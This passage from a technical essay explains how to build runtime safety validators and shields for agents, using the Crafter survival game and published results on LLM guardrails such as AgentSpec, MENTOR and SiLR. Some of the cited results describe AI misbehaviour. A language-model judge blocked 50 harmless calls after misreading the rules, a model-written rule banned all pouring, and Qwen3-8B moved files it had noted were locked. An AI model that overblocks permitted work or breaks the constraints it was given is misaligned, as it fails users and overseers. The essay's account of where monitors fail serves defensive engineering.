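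Learned approximations have the same weakness. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained a network to estimate the kernel of a system with six variables. In simulation, only 79.2% of the points sampled from the learned kernel could stay within the limits. Another shortcut is to look only a fixed number of steps ahead, as *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. In the corridor, looking two steps ahead would be the same as stopping after round 2, and would count the character as safe four cells from the lake with a full supply.

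Hand-written rules can be made to err on the cautious side. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) notes that a set of acceptable states lies inside the kernel if every state in it has an action that leads back into the set. A reviewer can therefore check whether every state the rules accept has an action that leads to another state they accept. The reachability check for water passes this test as long as the path stays open, because each step towards the lake shortens both the trip and the time left by one. A rule that only requires water above zero fails, because a character with one step of water left and no lake nearby satisfies the rule but has no action that will keep it satisfied.

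### Writing the rules in temporal logic

A builder can write these checks as ordinary code or as formulas. Gokhale and colleagues give the rules that their language model derives a single form:

G(condition ⇒ X(¬action))

G means "always", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". In words: always, if this condition holds, the next action must not be this one. A rule against sleeping near a zombie would be:

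G((zombie_near ∧ health_low) ⇒ X(¬sleep))

The program converts the formulas into automata, simple machines that move from state to state as events occur, and tests each proposed action against them. The notation can also express rules about order. For example, a builder can use the operator U, for "until", to forbid sleep until the character has a shelter.

Each name in such a formula stands for a statement that is either true or false. The logic can't compare numbers, such as checking that 21 is more than 20, so ordinary code has to run the threat or reachability check first and supply the answer under a name such as `water_reachable_after_mining`. A poor choice of statements limits what the rules can express. Gokhale and colleagues found that this was their system's most common cause of failure on household tasks, where a program generated the statements. There are 24 ways to put four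 plates into four boxes, one in each, and it is hard to write a single formula that covers them all.

A rule that requires something to happen "eventually" needs a deadline. Without one, the rule "if the character is thirsty, it must eventually drink" never blocks an action, because the character could always drink later. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) handles deadlines in traffic law with a countdown that starts when a condition becomes true, stops when the car responds, and records a violation if it runs out. One of its rules requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light if nothing is in the way. For survival, recording a violation at the deadline is too late, so the validator has to compare the time remaining with the time needed to reach water, which is again a reachability check.

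### Looking several steps ahead

When the policy proposes a whole plan, the validator can check several actions before the agent takes the first. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this while learning the preconditions and effects of actions by trial and error. A language model suggests a plan, and the program simulates the first five steps using its current estimates of those preconditions and effects. If an action's precondition fails, the program rejects that action and requests another, until it has five that pass.

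Zhu and colleagues tested the look-ahead by removing it. In Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen with two cooks, the number of restarts needed rose from 13 to 72 and the number of actions from 119 to 463. In RTFM, a simple monster-fighting game, restarts rose from 10 to 59. In ALFRED, a household simulator, the accuracy of the learned rules fell from 91 to 76 out of 100, though the number of actions barely changed. Looking ahead reduced wasted attempts, but these results come from a learning system whose rules may be wrong at first, so they don't measure how well a fixed set of survival rules would work.

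Five steps would also be too few for thirst. A plan can pass all five precondition checks and leave the character 30 steps from a lake with 20 steps of water. A survival validator should therefore add a test of where the plan ends:

```
def plan_ok(state, plan, k=5):
    for action in plan[:k]:
        if not can_work(state, action):
            return False
        state = predict(state, action)
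        if not alive(state):
            return False
    return recoverable(state)
```

The last line can be a reachability check for each need or, if there are several needs, a single check of the whole route. With this check, a short look-ahead can protect against a danger that develops slowly.

### Limits on predicted risk

The checks so far assume the worst case, which can be too strict when harm is unlikely. A risk limit rejects an action, or interrupts the agent, only when the estimated chance of harm is too high. The program that Wang and colleagues built estimates this chance from records of past runs. An expert first chooses a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and defines which combinations are unsafe. The program then counts how often the agent moved from one combination to another. In their example, the stove was on in the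 next state 31 of the 184 times the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, or about 17%. From these counts the program builds a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, and calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe from here on. It intervenes if this chance falls below a limit θ, so a higher θ is stricter.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a household agent run by GPT-4o-mini. The program either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

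| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest limit prevented nearly all unsafe behavior, mostly because it kept the agent from doing anything. With warnings, the agent remained far more useful, but about one run in seven was still unsafe.

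In tests with a simulated self-driving car, a limit of 0.3 raised no false alarms on safe drives. It gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning of a violation, but only 0.01 seconds in one scenario and 0.34 seconds before one collision, both too short for a car to react. A limit of 0.5 gave earlier warnings in several scenarios, but its false-alarm rate was 75%, and at 0.7 the rate was 100%. Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs, although they calculated that a statistical guarantee would take at least 185 runs for the car and 530 for the household agent.

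A deeper problem with using such a model as a validator is that it estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe if it behaves as it did in the records, 1 − *V*^π(*s*) in the notation above, while recoverability depends on *V*\*(*s*), the risk under the best possible policy. A clumsy agent beside a lake may have a poor record there even though it could easily save itself. The chain also rates the current state and not the proposed action, so the validator can't use it to compare the safety of two actions. That comparison would require records of what followed each action, and a hidden common cause could still distort it.

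If the causes are known, the builder can calculate the risk directly. But even if the risk of each step is limited, the risk over the whole game can still be high, because small risks add up.

### A worked example from Crafter

*From Laws to Motivation*, by Chen and colleagues, includes a Crafter observation to which all four kinds of check apply. The character has two health points, two units of food, no water and four units of energy. It is facing a plant to the north, with a table to the east, grass to the south and a path to the west. A zombie is "2 steps" to the south-east, which means the diagonally adjacent cell because the game adds horizontal and vertical steps. The character carries a stone sword, stone pickaxes, one stone and five pieces of iron. The observation lists no water or iron nearby.

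The first step is to work out how soon each danger could kill. A zombie's blow takes two health points from an awake character, so a single blow would be fatal, possibly on the next step. Thirst kills more slowly. The hidden health counter could be anywhere in its cycle, so the character will lose the first health point after 1 to 41 waking steps and the second 16 steps later. It will therefore die of thirst between step 17 and step 57, and a cautious validator has to use 17. Food will last at least 27 steps, so eating can wait.

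Suppose the policy proposes one of four actions.

**Attacking the zombie** fails the precondition check, because the character is facing the plant. It also fails the threat rule. The command would leave the zombie at distance 2, from which it can step onto the grass and strike in the same step, taking the character's health from 2 to 0. The chance that it reaches the grass is 20.5%. The zombie heads for the character nine times in ten, but from an exact diagonal it tries the vertical route four times in five, and here the table blocks that route. A deliberate move to the grass therefore has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2, and a random one adds 0.1 × 0.25. Stepping south to fight would be worse, because the character would then be beside the zombie, which would strike with a probability of at least 95% unless it was still recovering from an earlier blow. The zombie has five points of health and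 the stone sword does three points of damage, so the character would need two hits.

The validator rejects sleep, even though its precondition holds because energy is below its maximum. Restoring five units of energy takes about 55 steps, and a single blow in that time would be fatal. If the zombie stayed on the diagonal until it moved in, the chance of a blow within ten steps would be 1 − 0.795^10, or about 90%.

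The command **gather iron** would do nothing, because the character has the right pickaxe but no iron in front of it, and would leave the character standing next to a zombie. If the command means "go and look for iron", the trip would use up steps the character needs for finding water, and it already has five pieces of iron.

**Search for water.** The validator can evaluate only the first move of this search. The plant and the table block the way north and east, and a move south leads to the zombie. A move west increases the distance to 3, so the zombie can't strike before step 2 and the character is safe from it for now. The reachability check still fails. The agent sees four cells to either side and three up or down, so reaching and drinking from an unseen lake would take at least four steps, with no upper limit. Because *L* is unknown, the validator can't show that *n*(*a*) + *L* + *m*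 ≤ 17.

Every other command, including standing still, also fails, because none gives the validator a known route to water. The character may still survive, since a lake may lie just beyond the edge of the view. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no fixed policy can guarantee safety for all time outside the largest safe set, but the validator can't determine whether the character is outside that set.

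If the validator treats all its rules as equal, it rejects everything, and the agent is left with whatever fallback action the builder has chosen. The builder can avoid this by ranking the rules in advance according to how soon each danger can kill. In this case the ranking would be:

1. Reject any action that could be fatal on the next step, if another action could not.
2. Among the remaining actions, prefer one that could help with the need that will kill soonest.
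3. Consider other goals only once every need passes its reachability check.

The first rule removes attacking, sleeping, standing still and moving south. The second favours searching for water, so the validator lets the character move west and records that it accepted the move but could not certify it. Each step west brings seven new cells into view. If one contains water and the agent can see a path to it, *L* has a numeric value and the reachability check can give a definite answer.

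## Giving the rules accurate facts about the situation

The checks in the previous section all assumed that the validator knows the state, but a correct rule can give a wrong verdict when it receives a wrong fact. Suppose the character has three units of water, a lake is 40 steps away, and the policy proposes a 30-step detour to mine iron. Three units last at most 63 steps, so the reachability check should reject the detour. If the program that reads the screen mistakes the 3 for an 8, the same check calculates that the water will last at least 148 steps and accepts the detour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that a shield implicitly depends on some way of estimating the state.

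### How facts go wrong

Such a misreading is easy to make in Crafter, where the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image. Each map cell is seven pixels wide and, going by Hafner's drawing code, the digit for the water level is only four pixels wide.

At night, which lasts about 125 of every 300 steps, the code adds random noise to the map but not to the digits below it. At the darkest point, noise makes up about 10% of the picture in the cell just east of the character and about 80% in the easternmost visible cell. Distant zombies, which the character still has time to avoid, are therefore the hardest to see.

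Other threats are outside the agent's view. The nearest cells it can't see are four cells to the north and south, and a zombie there could strike on the third step. If no zombies are visible, a character standing still is therefore guaranteed only two steps without being hit by one, while a full sleep takes about 100 steps.

Facts also become outdated at different rates. A lake stays where it is unless the character covers it with stone, so the validator can rely on an old sighting. An old sighting of a table is less reliable because arrows destroy tables they hit. Cows and zombies move up to one cell per step, so a zombie last seen seven cells away could be four cells away three steps later, even if the character stood still. A validator can store the time of each sighting and assume the worst-case movement since then.

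The validator should not rely on the policy's own notes for facts about the situation. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had small language models archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Messages announced that a file's lock had switched but did not give the new setting, which a simple program could always work out by replaying the history. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a message then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases when its old notes were in the prompt and in 10 when they were not. With the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21. Even an accurate table of every file's state did not ensure a safe action, so the table needs to go to a validator as well as to the policy.

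Some facts never appear on the screen, including the thirst and health counters and each zombie's countdown to its next blow. That countdown runs only while the zombie is next to the character. A validator that recorded the last blow can track the countdown unless two zombies swap places in the dark. It should then assume that either can strike immediately.

The last kind of failure occurs when the available statements cannot express a condition the rules need. Crafter's zombies do not move or attack diagonally, so a sleeping character is safe from them if all four neighbouring cells are blocked. If the only available statement is `stone_nearby`, it will be true even when one side is open, so no rule built from it can check whether the character is fully enclosed. LogicGuard had this problem with household tasks.

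### Reading the simulator or reading the picture

A builder can avoid many of these problems by taking facts directly from the game. After each step, Crafter also returns the exact inventory, the character's position and a map of the whole world, including every creature. Hafner calls this privileged information and forbids the agent to observe it.

A validator that used the full map would pass some of that information to the policy. If the validator blocks a step north for no visible reason, the policy can infer that something dangerous is there. The agent's scores would then not be comparable with those of agents that see only the picture. The same rules would also do worse on a robot, which has no such map. The builder should therefore state which facts the validator reads. The safest use of the full map is offline, to label pictures and measure how often a detector is wrong.

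The extra output has gaps too. It leaves out the hidden counters, whether the character is asleep, and which way it is facing. The precondition for mining depends on that direction, which the validator can work out from the last movement command, since the character turns even when something blocks its way. The validator has to skip commands given during sleep because the game ignores them.

A language model can do worse with exact facts in words than with pixels. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same state of Craftax, a larger game based on Crafter, in three formats. The model earned 11.4% of the maximum reward from a grid of text symbols, 3.7% from pixels and 0.3% from the game's original text description, each averaged over only five games. The researchers suggest that with the grid, the model doesn't have to rebuild a map from coordinates.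 Ordinary code can use coordinates directly, so a builder may want to give the validator coordinates and the policy a grid.

### When an agent believes it has succeeded

Perception errors can also hide the need for help. *CausalMind* (Lejeune, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested agents in iTHOR, a simulated home. The system uses a learned model to update the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and a separate critic to judge whether a task is complete, rather than a validator with hand-written rules.

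The agent picked up an egg in 80% of attempts on its own and in all attempts with a second agent as its teacher. It never fried one, with or without the teacher. In many runs the critic wrongly declared a task complete, so the agent did not ask the teacher for help. This error was most common when the egg was in the pan but the stove was off, and Lejeune attributes it partly to the vision model.

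The thesis does not show how much of the failure was due to vision. The learned model also almost always proposed "Move Around", and objects that fell on the floor were often permanently lost. A run with facts from the simulator would have helped separate these causes.

A causal rule could have caught the mistake about the egg, because an egg can't cook in a pan on a stove that has been off the whole time. Survival dependencies can test readings the same way they test actions. Crafter's water level never changes by more than one unit in a step, so a reading that jumps from 3 to 8 must be wrong. The validator can keep its earlier estimate and wait for the next picture. This test catches sudden errors but not a reading that has been wrong from the start.

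### Holding an action until somebody has looked

Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a checker for a voice assistant in a simulated car. Claude Opus 4.8 drafts each reply and command, and the checker examines the draft before it takes effect. A language model first translates the car's policy, which a person wrote, into the checker's rules.

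The checker includes 25 deterministic gates, which are pieces of ordinary code that always give the same result for the same input. For example, the policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the assistant drafts the air conditioning command without having read the window positions, a gate called "gather before act" holds the command until the assistant reads them. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the checker then sends the draft back with the two missing commands, which close the first two windows.

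This gate only tests whether the assistant has ever taken the reading. Another part of the checker updates old readings with the predicted effects of later commands, and marks a value as unknown if it can't predict the effect. *STALE* (2026) describes a similar rule that marks an entry in an agent's long-term memory as unknown when the old value is unsafe to rely on but there is no evidence for a new one. Updating readings this way may be enough for car windows, which move on command, but a zombie moves by itself, so a survival validator also needs an age limit on each reading.

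The test used 30 hidden tasks from CAR-bench, which according to *TRACE* (2026) gives the assistant 58 tools and 19 policies to follow. With three attempts at each task, the system of Bouchekir and colleagues succeeded every time on 16 tasks and at least once on 24, compared with 15 and 20 for the organisers' baseline. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show what the gather gate contributed.

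The system did best on tasks where the organisers had removed something the assistant needed, such as a tool, and worst on ambiguous requests. Code can check whether the assistant asked the driver a question but, as Bouchekir and colleagues note, not whether it should have asked. The checks also do nothing where no rule covers the task.

Two of its features would be dangerous in a survival validator. A gate that crashes raises no objection, so the draft can pass. If the gates keep sending back a change that the assistant has already undone, the checker also relaxes the gather gate for the rest of the turn. Both features keep a conversation going, but a survival validator should treat a crashed check as an unknown fact, not as approval. The checker is also far too slow for a robot near a staircase, since each turn took 19.2 seconds, against 3.2 for the baseline.

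### What to do about an unknown fact

If the validator can't establish a fact, the builder can program it to treat the unknown as dangerous or as safe, send the agent to look, or leave the decision to someone else.

Caution makes sense when the harm would be permanent, as with a dark cell that may contain lava. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies this caution by having the perception program return a set of possible states instead of one. The shield accepts an action only if it would be allowed in all of them. The set contains the true state with a probability the builder chooses, provided the calibration examples resemble what the agent meets later.

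Caution may leave the agent with no action it is allowed to take. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, measured this in four simulations. In one, an aircraft followed a runway while a neural network estimated its position from a camera. A shield that relied on a single best estimate of the network's error rates let the aircraft leave the safe zone in 35.5% of runs and blocked every action at some point in 15.5%. With a more cautious shield, which allowed for a range of error rates, these figures were 25.5% and 21.5%. The share of runs that avoided both problems rose from 49% to 53%.

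In another simulation, an agent had to avoid obstacles and refuel in time, but couldn't observe whether its tank was empty. One cautious shield prevented all failures by halting every run. With a simple shield that used only the latest observation, the agent completed about 97% of runs safely. The simulation counted halts separately from failures, but a thirsty character will die if it stands still.

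Treating the unknown as safe is sometimes necessary, because an agent that refused to enter unseen territory would never find its first lake. This is reasonable when danger is rare, or when the agent can still retreat after finding danger.

Looking first is best when a look is cheap and likely to settle the question. Let *p* be the chance of danger, *H* the harm if the agent acts and the danger is real, *B* the cost of blocking the action, and *C* the cost of a look that always gives the right answer. The expected costs are:

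- act without looking: *pH*
- block without looking: *B*
- look, and block only if there is danger: *C* + *pB*

With *p* = 0.2, *H* = 10 and *B* = 1, the expected loss is 2 from acting and 1 from blocking, so a look is worthwhile if the loss from looking is less than 0.8. The look also has to pass the survival checks, because walking round a corner to see whether a zombie is there could be more dangerous than the action being checked.

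Abstaining works only if someone can take over. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a system can abort or return to manual control when its shield allows no action. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and wait for a pilot, but in Crafter no one can take over, and the agent gets thirstier while it waits.

A builder can also pass the uncertainty on to the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) feeds noisy sensor readings into safety rules as probabilities, so a rule can react to a 30% chance of an obstacle. The chosen option belongs in the rule file next to the fact it concerns, because lava and unexplored grass need different options.

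### A detector that misses one zombie in ten

Suppose a program that detects zombies in the picture misses 10% of those in view, and the threat-proximity rule is otherwise perfect. The rule can't react to the missed zombies, so if they are as dangerous as the others, it can prevent at most 90% of deaths from zombies. If zombies would have killed the agent in 50 of 1,000 games without the rule, they will still kill it in about five, even if the rule uses a better formula for distance or damage.

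Checking more pictures can raise this limit. If the validator assumes a zombie is present whenever any of *k* pictures shows one, it misses a zombie only when none of the pictures shows it. If each picture has a miss rate of *m* and errors are independent, the chance of this is *m*^*k*. With a 10% miss rate, the validator misses 1% of zombies using two pictures and 0.1% using three.

But the errors usually share causes. Suppose 80% of zombies are in clear view, where the detector misses 2%, and 20% are near the edge of the picture at night, where it misses 42%. The average is still 10%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, the detector now misses 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6%, of zombies in both of two looks. If it always misses the same tenth of zombies, the miss rate stays at 10% however many times it looks.

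| Looks | Missed, independent errors | Missed, clear and dark views mixed | Missed, fixed blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% |

Crafter is closest to the middle case. The code draws fresh noise for every picture, but the noise is always heaviest at the edges and the dark tint remains. Each picture also normally uses a step. A zombie walking straight at a waiting character appears in three pictures before its first possible blow if it comes from the east or west, and in only two if it comes from the north or south. Calling the game's `render` function gives an extra picture without using a step. At night, however, the noise comes from the same random number generator that moves the zombies, so the extra picture changes the rest of the game and would spoil the paired experiments described earlier.

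Checking extra pictures also increases false blocks. If a detector reports a nonexistent zombie in 5% of pictures, it will do so at least once in three independent pictures about 14% of the time.

The 10% is an estimate, so Scarbro and Mangal use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for finding the range of error rates consistent with a limited number of labelled examples. If a detector misses 20 of 200 zombies, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 15%, so a cautious builder should expect the rule to prevent no more than 85% of these deaths with a single look. They estimate error rates separately for each true state because the overall rate depends on which states the agent visits. If a new policy stayed out later and half of the zombies it met were in the dark group, the same detector would miss 22% of all the zombies it met.

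## Deciding what happens after a rejection

Blocking an action does not make the agent safe. When the validator stops the thirsty character from mining, it is no closer to the lake, and standing still could also kill it. The builder can remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses, or respond to a rejection by returning the reason and asking the policy again, carrying out a fallback action, or asking a person.

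### Writing the response into the rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a language in which each rule includes its own response. A rule has a trigger (the event that starts the check), a list of conditions, and an enforcement (what happens if all the conditions are true). A Crafter rule in this form could be:

```
rule @no_sleep_in_the_open
trigger
    sleep
check
    !all_sides_blocked
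enforce
    invoke_action(place_stone)
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If the policy proposes sleep while any side of the character is open, the program places a stone instead. The conditions describe the danger, unlike preconditions, which must be true before an action is allowed.

After rejecting an action, AgentSpec can end the task, ask the user to approve the action, carry out a predefined action, or tell the language model which rule it broke and let it reconsider. A predefined action needs its own check. If the character has no stones, the rule above would waste a step trying to place one and leave the character exposed.

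Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent that carries out household instructions, some of them hazardous, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The hazardous tasks fell into ten categories. Without rules, the agent completed up to 78.57% of the tasks in a category, and with rules it completed none in any category. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules' conditions took about a millisecond. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the result shows that the program enforces its rules reliably, but not how many dangers a rule writer would think of unprompted.

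The same tests show why a response should be no stronger than necessary. OpenAI's o1 model wrote one rule that banned all pouring, which would also stop the agent from watering a houseplant, and another that made a self-driving car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. The hand-written driving rule instead increased the car's following distance once the vehicle in front was within ten metres.

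### Removing forbidden actions in advance

If the policy chooses from a short list, the validator can check the whole list first and let the policy choose only from what passes. This is called masking. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the formula. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, and let *S*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if the validator accepts the action and 0 if it doesn't. The new probability is

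π(*a*|*s*) × *S*(*s*, *a*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the total probability of all the accepted actions. Suppose a tired, thirsty character is standing in the open beside a lake, and its policy gives sleeping a probability of 0.7, drinking 0.2 and collecting a sapling 0.1. If the validator forbids sleeping, *Z* is 0.3, and the chance of drinking rises to two thirds.

Masking avoids repeated proposals and preserves the policy's order of preference among the remaining actions. The validator has to check every action at every step, which is easy for Crafter's 17 commands but impossible for a language model that can write any command. The learning algorithm also has to support masking, and not all do. If no action passes, *Z* is zero and the formula fails, so the paper's method switches to a default policy.

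### Returning the reason and asking again

A language model can read an explanation, so the usual response is to send the proposal back with the name of the broken rule. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared this with a bare refusal for five models that call software tools. Without a reason, the agents often tried the same call again. Giving a reason cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also raised the share of denied actions for which the agents met the missing requirement and then repeated the call successfully, from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

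These gains are modest partly because some requirements can't be met. A rejection message should help the policy more if it includes a permitted next step as well as the reason. For example, "Rejected: mining leaves the lake out of reach" could be followed by "walk west."

An agent can get stuck if a rejection doesn't suggest an alternative. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to book a business-class flight that the company's rules did not allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and five runs ended with no flight booked. In another task, a language model acting as judge blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it had misread the rules.

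The builder has to limit how many times the agent can propose another action after a rejection. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) examined 70 agent systems and found that their loops commonly had no formal limit on attempts to recover from a failure. It recommends a fixed series of responses, so that a model that keeps failing can't retry forever. For a survival validator, the series could be two more proposals and then a fallback action. Crafter pauses while the policy computes, so extra proposals don't lower the agent's water level. A moving robot also needs a time limit, because its situation changes while it computes a new proposal.

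### Checking again just before the action

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, combine limited retries with a final check. In their simulation, language models play hunter-gatherers with different moral outlooks, who die if their health reaches zero. The program checks each response in three layers:

1. **Format.** If the response is incomplete or badly formed, the program asks again, up to a fixed number of times.
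2. **Context.** The program checks whether the target exists and whether the agent has enough health to pay for the action. If not, it returns an explanation and allows a limited number of further attempts.
3. **Execution.** The program repeats the health check using the current state and looks for conflicts, such as two agents wanting the same plant. There are no more attempts at this point. An action that fails has no effect, and the agent sees the failure in its history.

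The last layer matters because another agent may have changed the situation since the earlier check. In Crafter, a zombie could also change it if the game did not wait for the policy.

An agent can have enough health to take an action and still not survive it. Hunting uses one health point, but if the hunt fails, the animal strikes back. A hunter with three points is allowed to hunt, yet it will die if the counterattack takes two more. Giving away health is a slower danger. An agent must have more health than it gives away, so no single gift can kill it, but in one run an agent devoted to its family gave its offspring so much over repeated gifts that it could not recover. A survival validator would need a threat rule for the hunt and a reachability check for the gifts.

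### Delivering the verdict through text or token probabilities

Anand and colleagues built MENTOR for agents that follow written procedures, such as a company's travel rules. Claude Opus 5 translates the procedure into formal rules once, in advance. A program then works out which tool calls would make it impossible to follow the procedure and which would bring the task closer to completion. It can pass this information to the agent in two ways.

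If the prompt shield blocks a call, it writes a message that includes the broken rule and a specific call that would be allowed. If it allows a call but some required steps remain, it adds a reminder of those steps.

The token shield changes what the language model is likely to write. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each chosen according to a probability. Let *p* be the probability of a token. The token shield changes it to

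- 0, if the token could only lead to a forbidden tool name or would complete a forbidden value,
- *p* + *ηb*, if the token continues a useful call,
- *p*, in all other cases,

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The constant *η* was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter *b* starts at 1 and rises each time the agent fails to make the useful call. In the lake example, treating each command as one token, the shield would set sleeping to 0 and raise drinking from 0.2 to 0.7. After rescaling, the chance of drinking is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, compared with 67% from masking alone. A final check is still necessary because the shield handles each part of a call separately, so a forbidden combination can get through.

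The table shows the percentage of tasks in a simulated bank that four models completed correctly in all five of five runs.

| Model | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 76 | 43 |
| Qwen3 | 37 | 80 | 63 |
| Qwen3.6 | 82 | 90 | 84 |
| Gemma 4 | 33 | 80 | 67 |

The prompt shield also performed best for all four models in a healthcare test. Anand and colleagues recommend the token shield for weak models that can't follow written advice. On another benchmark, it raised Llama 3.1's score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%, while messages sometimes failed to help. But Llama 3.1 was also the weakest model in the bank test, where it did much better with messages, so a builder should test both shields before choosing.

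The token shield also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The prompt shield works without them, and it raised GPT-5.4 mini from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 55% to 64%. Part of these gains probably comes from the reminders after permitted calls, so they don't isolate the effect of explaining rejections.

### Substituting an action

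A fallback action doesn't require the policy to do anything, so it is the best response when time is short. Pranger and Könighofer describe three ways to choose one. The builder can pick a fixed action, such as braking, or have the program choose the available action with the lowest risk. The program can also choose the safe action to which the policy assigns the highest value, which changes the agent's plans least. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a similar method: the policy submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first one that passes.

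A thirsty character in Crafter needs a fallback that gets it water, such as a short procedure that walks to the nearest known lake and drinks, with the threat rules checking every step. Crafter's "do nothing" command is a poor fallback here, although braking is a sensible one for a car on an empty road. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even a fallback proven to be safe can make the agent worse at its task. For example, if the drinking procedure takes over whenever the character is slightly thirsty, the character will stay near the lake and never find iron.

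### Asking a person

A person can judge cases that the rule writer did not foresee. In the AgentSpec tests on programs written by a language model, the rules flagged 333. The researchers, acting as the user, found 58 of these harmless and let them run. Always ending the task after a rejection would have blocked all 58. The approvals also show where the rules are too broad, since they all came from four of the 25 risk categories and included all 24 flagged programs in a category about loading stored data.

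Asking a person after a rejection, like abstaining over an unknown fact, works only if someone is available and the agent can wait safely. The rule therefore needs a time limit and a fallback for when nobody answers. People also tire of approving harmless requests and may stop reading them, so the builder should reserve questions for rare cases.

### When the rules forbid everything

A deadlock occurs when the validator rejects every available action. Two rules that are each reasonable can together cause a deadlock. Suppose one rule keeps the character in its shelter until daylight, and another makes it leave for water when it has less than 60 steps' supply. At nightfall, the character has full health and 50 steps of water left, and the night will last 125 steps. The validator rejects leaving under the first rule and staying under the second.

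The builder can settle this by working out how each choice would affect the character's health. If the character stays awake in its shelter, its water runs out at step 50. It loses its first health point between steps 66 and 91 and another every 16 steps after that, so it reaches daylight with five or six points left. Thirst would not kill it until well after dawn, but if it went out in the dark, zombies could kill it within a few dozen steps. The validator should therefore let it stay despite the water rule, as long as the lake is close enough to reach in the morning.

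Pranger and Könighofer's software uses risk estimates to resolve deadlocks, where every action exceeds the risk limit. The shield then allows the action with the lowest risk, or several if they tie. Each estimate assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action. With a limit of 0.01 and three actions whose risks are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.4, the agent would have to take the first.

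Hand-written rules usually give a yes or no, so they don't show which violation is least serious. The validator can instead rank violations by how soon each danger can kill, which is how the earlier case of the thirsty character beside a zombie was resolved. LogicGuard drops rules that fire too often, but this is riskier because a survival rule may fire often when the danger keeps returning.

### When the agent is already in trouble

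A rule that helps to prevent a bad state can also forbid the only way out of it. Suppose the character has no water, and the rule accepts an action only if the character will have water afterwards. Unless the character is next to a lake, the rule rejects every action, including a step towards one.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied this problem in simulated power grids. A language model had to fix grids in which some lines were already overloaded, and each case needed more than one action. The program tries each proposal on a copy of the simulation before deciding whether to apply it. Let *S*(*s*) be the set of overloaded lines in state *s*, *σᵢ*(*s*) the amount by which line *i* is overloaded, and *s′* the state after the action. The program accepts the action if

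*S*(*s′*) ⊆ *S*(*s*), and

*σᵢ*(*s′*) ≤ max(1.05 *σᵢ*(*s*), *σᵢ*(*s*) + 0.001) for every line *i* in *S*(*s*).

The action must not overload any new line or increase any existing overload by more than about 5%. The rule allows small increases because the model can only choose from a limited set of adjustments. An accepted action gets the verdict PASS if no overloads remain and SAFE_PROGRESS if some do. After a rejection, the model can propose another action, up to three per step over eight steps.

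The researchers compared this rule with simpler ones, using the model Qwen3-14B. They ran three of the scenarios seven times each and all 24 scenarios five times each.

| The program accepts an action if | Recovered, 3 scenarios | Recovered, 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| no overload remains | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| the total overload grows by no more than 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| it overloads no new line | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
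| it meets both SiLR conditions | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

With no checks, the model recovered in only one of 21 runs. The zeros in the first row were inevitable because no single action could fix any of these grids, so the second row is more informative. A rule based on the total can accept an action that looks good now but leaves the model unable to make further progress. A stricter rule rejects that action, so the model looks for another.

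A total can also fall while one danger grows. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line is now close to failing. The rule about new lines also accepts this action, and only the limit on each line rejects it. A validator in Crafter would have the same problem if it added up the character's needs and let a large meal make up for running out of water.

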